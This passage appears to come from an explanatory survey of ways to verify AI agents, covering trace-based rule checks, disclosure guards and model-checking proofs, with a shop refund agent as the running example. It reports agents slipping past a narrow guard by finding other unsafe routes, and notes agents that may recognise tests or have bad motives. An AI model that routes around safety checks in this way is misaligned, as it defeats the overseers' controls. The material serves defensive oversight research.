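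The same trace and rule always give the same verdict, so another person can repeat the check. When a run fails, the program can show which event broke which rule. For a shop that must show an auditor that every refund followed an identity check, a repeatable verdict is more useful than a language model's opinion that the agent behaved responsibly. Shops and banks use similar controls for people. For example, requiring two employees to approve a large payment is useful even though it doesn't reveal their motives.

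Such a rule worked well in a second experiment by Pandey and colleagues, in which an agent based on Qwen3-30B shared calendar information under a limit on total disclosure. Each disclosure was permitted on its own, but in 22 of 60 runs the total exceeded the limit. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose left 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total left none and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs, without needing any information about why the agent shared too much.

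A narrow check helps less if the agent can cause the same harm another way. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This single study needs replication, but it suggests that a narrow check is most useful where the agent has no other route, such as in front of the only tool that can pay refunds.

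### Proofs about every run

A trace check covers one run, while model checking covers every run that a formal model of the system allows. Nobody has a complete formal model of a large language model, so any model-checking proof about an agent that uses one has to assume something about how the language model behaves.

The safest assumption is that the language model may choose any action the surrounding software allows. *AgentVerify* (2026) makes this assumption by treating the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine. If the shop's code offers the refund tool only after a successful identity check, every path to a refund includes that check, so rule 1 holds whatever the language model does, even if it recognises tests or has bad motives. This proof is stronger than any number of passing runs, provided that the state machine matches the code in use. But `F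 email` can't be proved this way, because the language model may never send the email. The proof also doesn't cover what an email would contain.

The paper's experiment offers little evidence about such proofs, because it checked recorded traces from 15 synthetic scenarios. The best method scored 86.67%, compared with 80% for simple checks on each action, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

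Developers can prove more if they fix more of the agent's route in code. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes workflows as fixed graphs that connect agents, tools and points where a person must approve something. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts such graphs from source code for four agent frameworks and checks, for example, whether the agent can reach a destructive tool without human review. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it does not prove that the language model's output is true. A fixed graph also makes the agent less flexible. If the developer includes only the route of R1, the agent can't take the equally correct route of R2.

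*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents another method, which includes the language model's actual choices. A program describes each reachable state in a prompt, gets an action from the language model and follows the possible consequences. This requires a mathematical model of the environment, decisions that depend only on the current state, and fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The refund agent doesn't meet these requirements, because its decisions depend on the whole conversation and nobody has a mathematical model of everything its customers might write.

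Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, assume that the language model is capable of doing each step. Their proofs use Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Every step has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which should hold after it. If Π is the information available before a step v, the assumption is:

Π ⊨ pre(v) ⇒ there is a possible result Π′ of running the language model on v such that Π′ ⊨ post(v)

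Here ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof assumes that the language model can produce a correct result, not that it always will. Given that assumption, it shows that each step receives what it needs from earlier steps. For the refund agent, attempting the proof could reveal that the confirmation step needs an amount that no earlier step looks up. The proof couldn't show that the agent will report the customer's answer correctly.

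Such proofs can still help developers choose a better workflow. Across five language models, workflows that passed verification did 14.80% better on software tasks and 9.07% better on questions about research papers than those that failed. To find out whether the assumption held in a particular run, Wang and colleagues check each step's result in the trace against its postconditions, using a language model to judge conditions written only in plain English.
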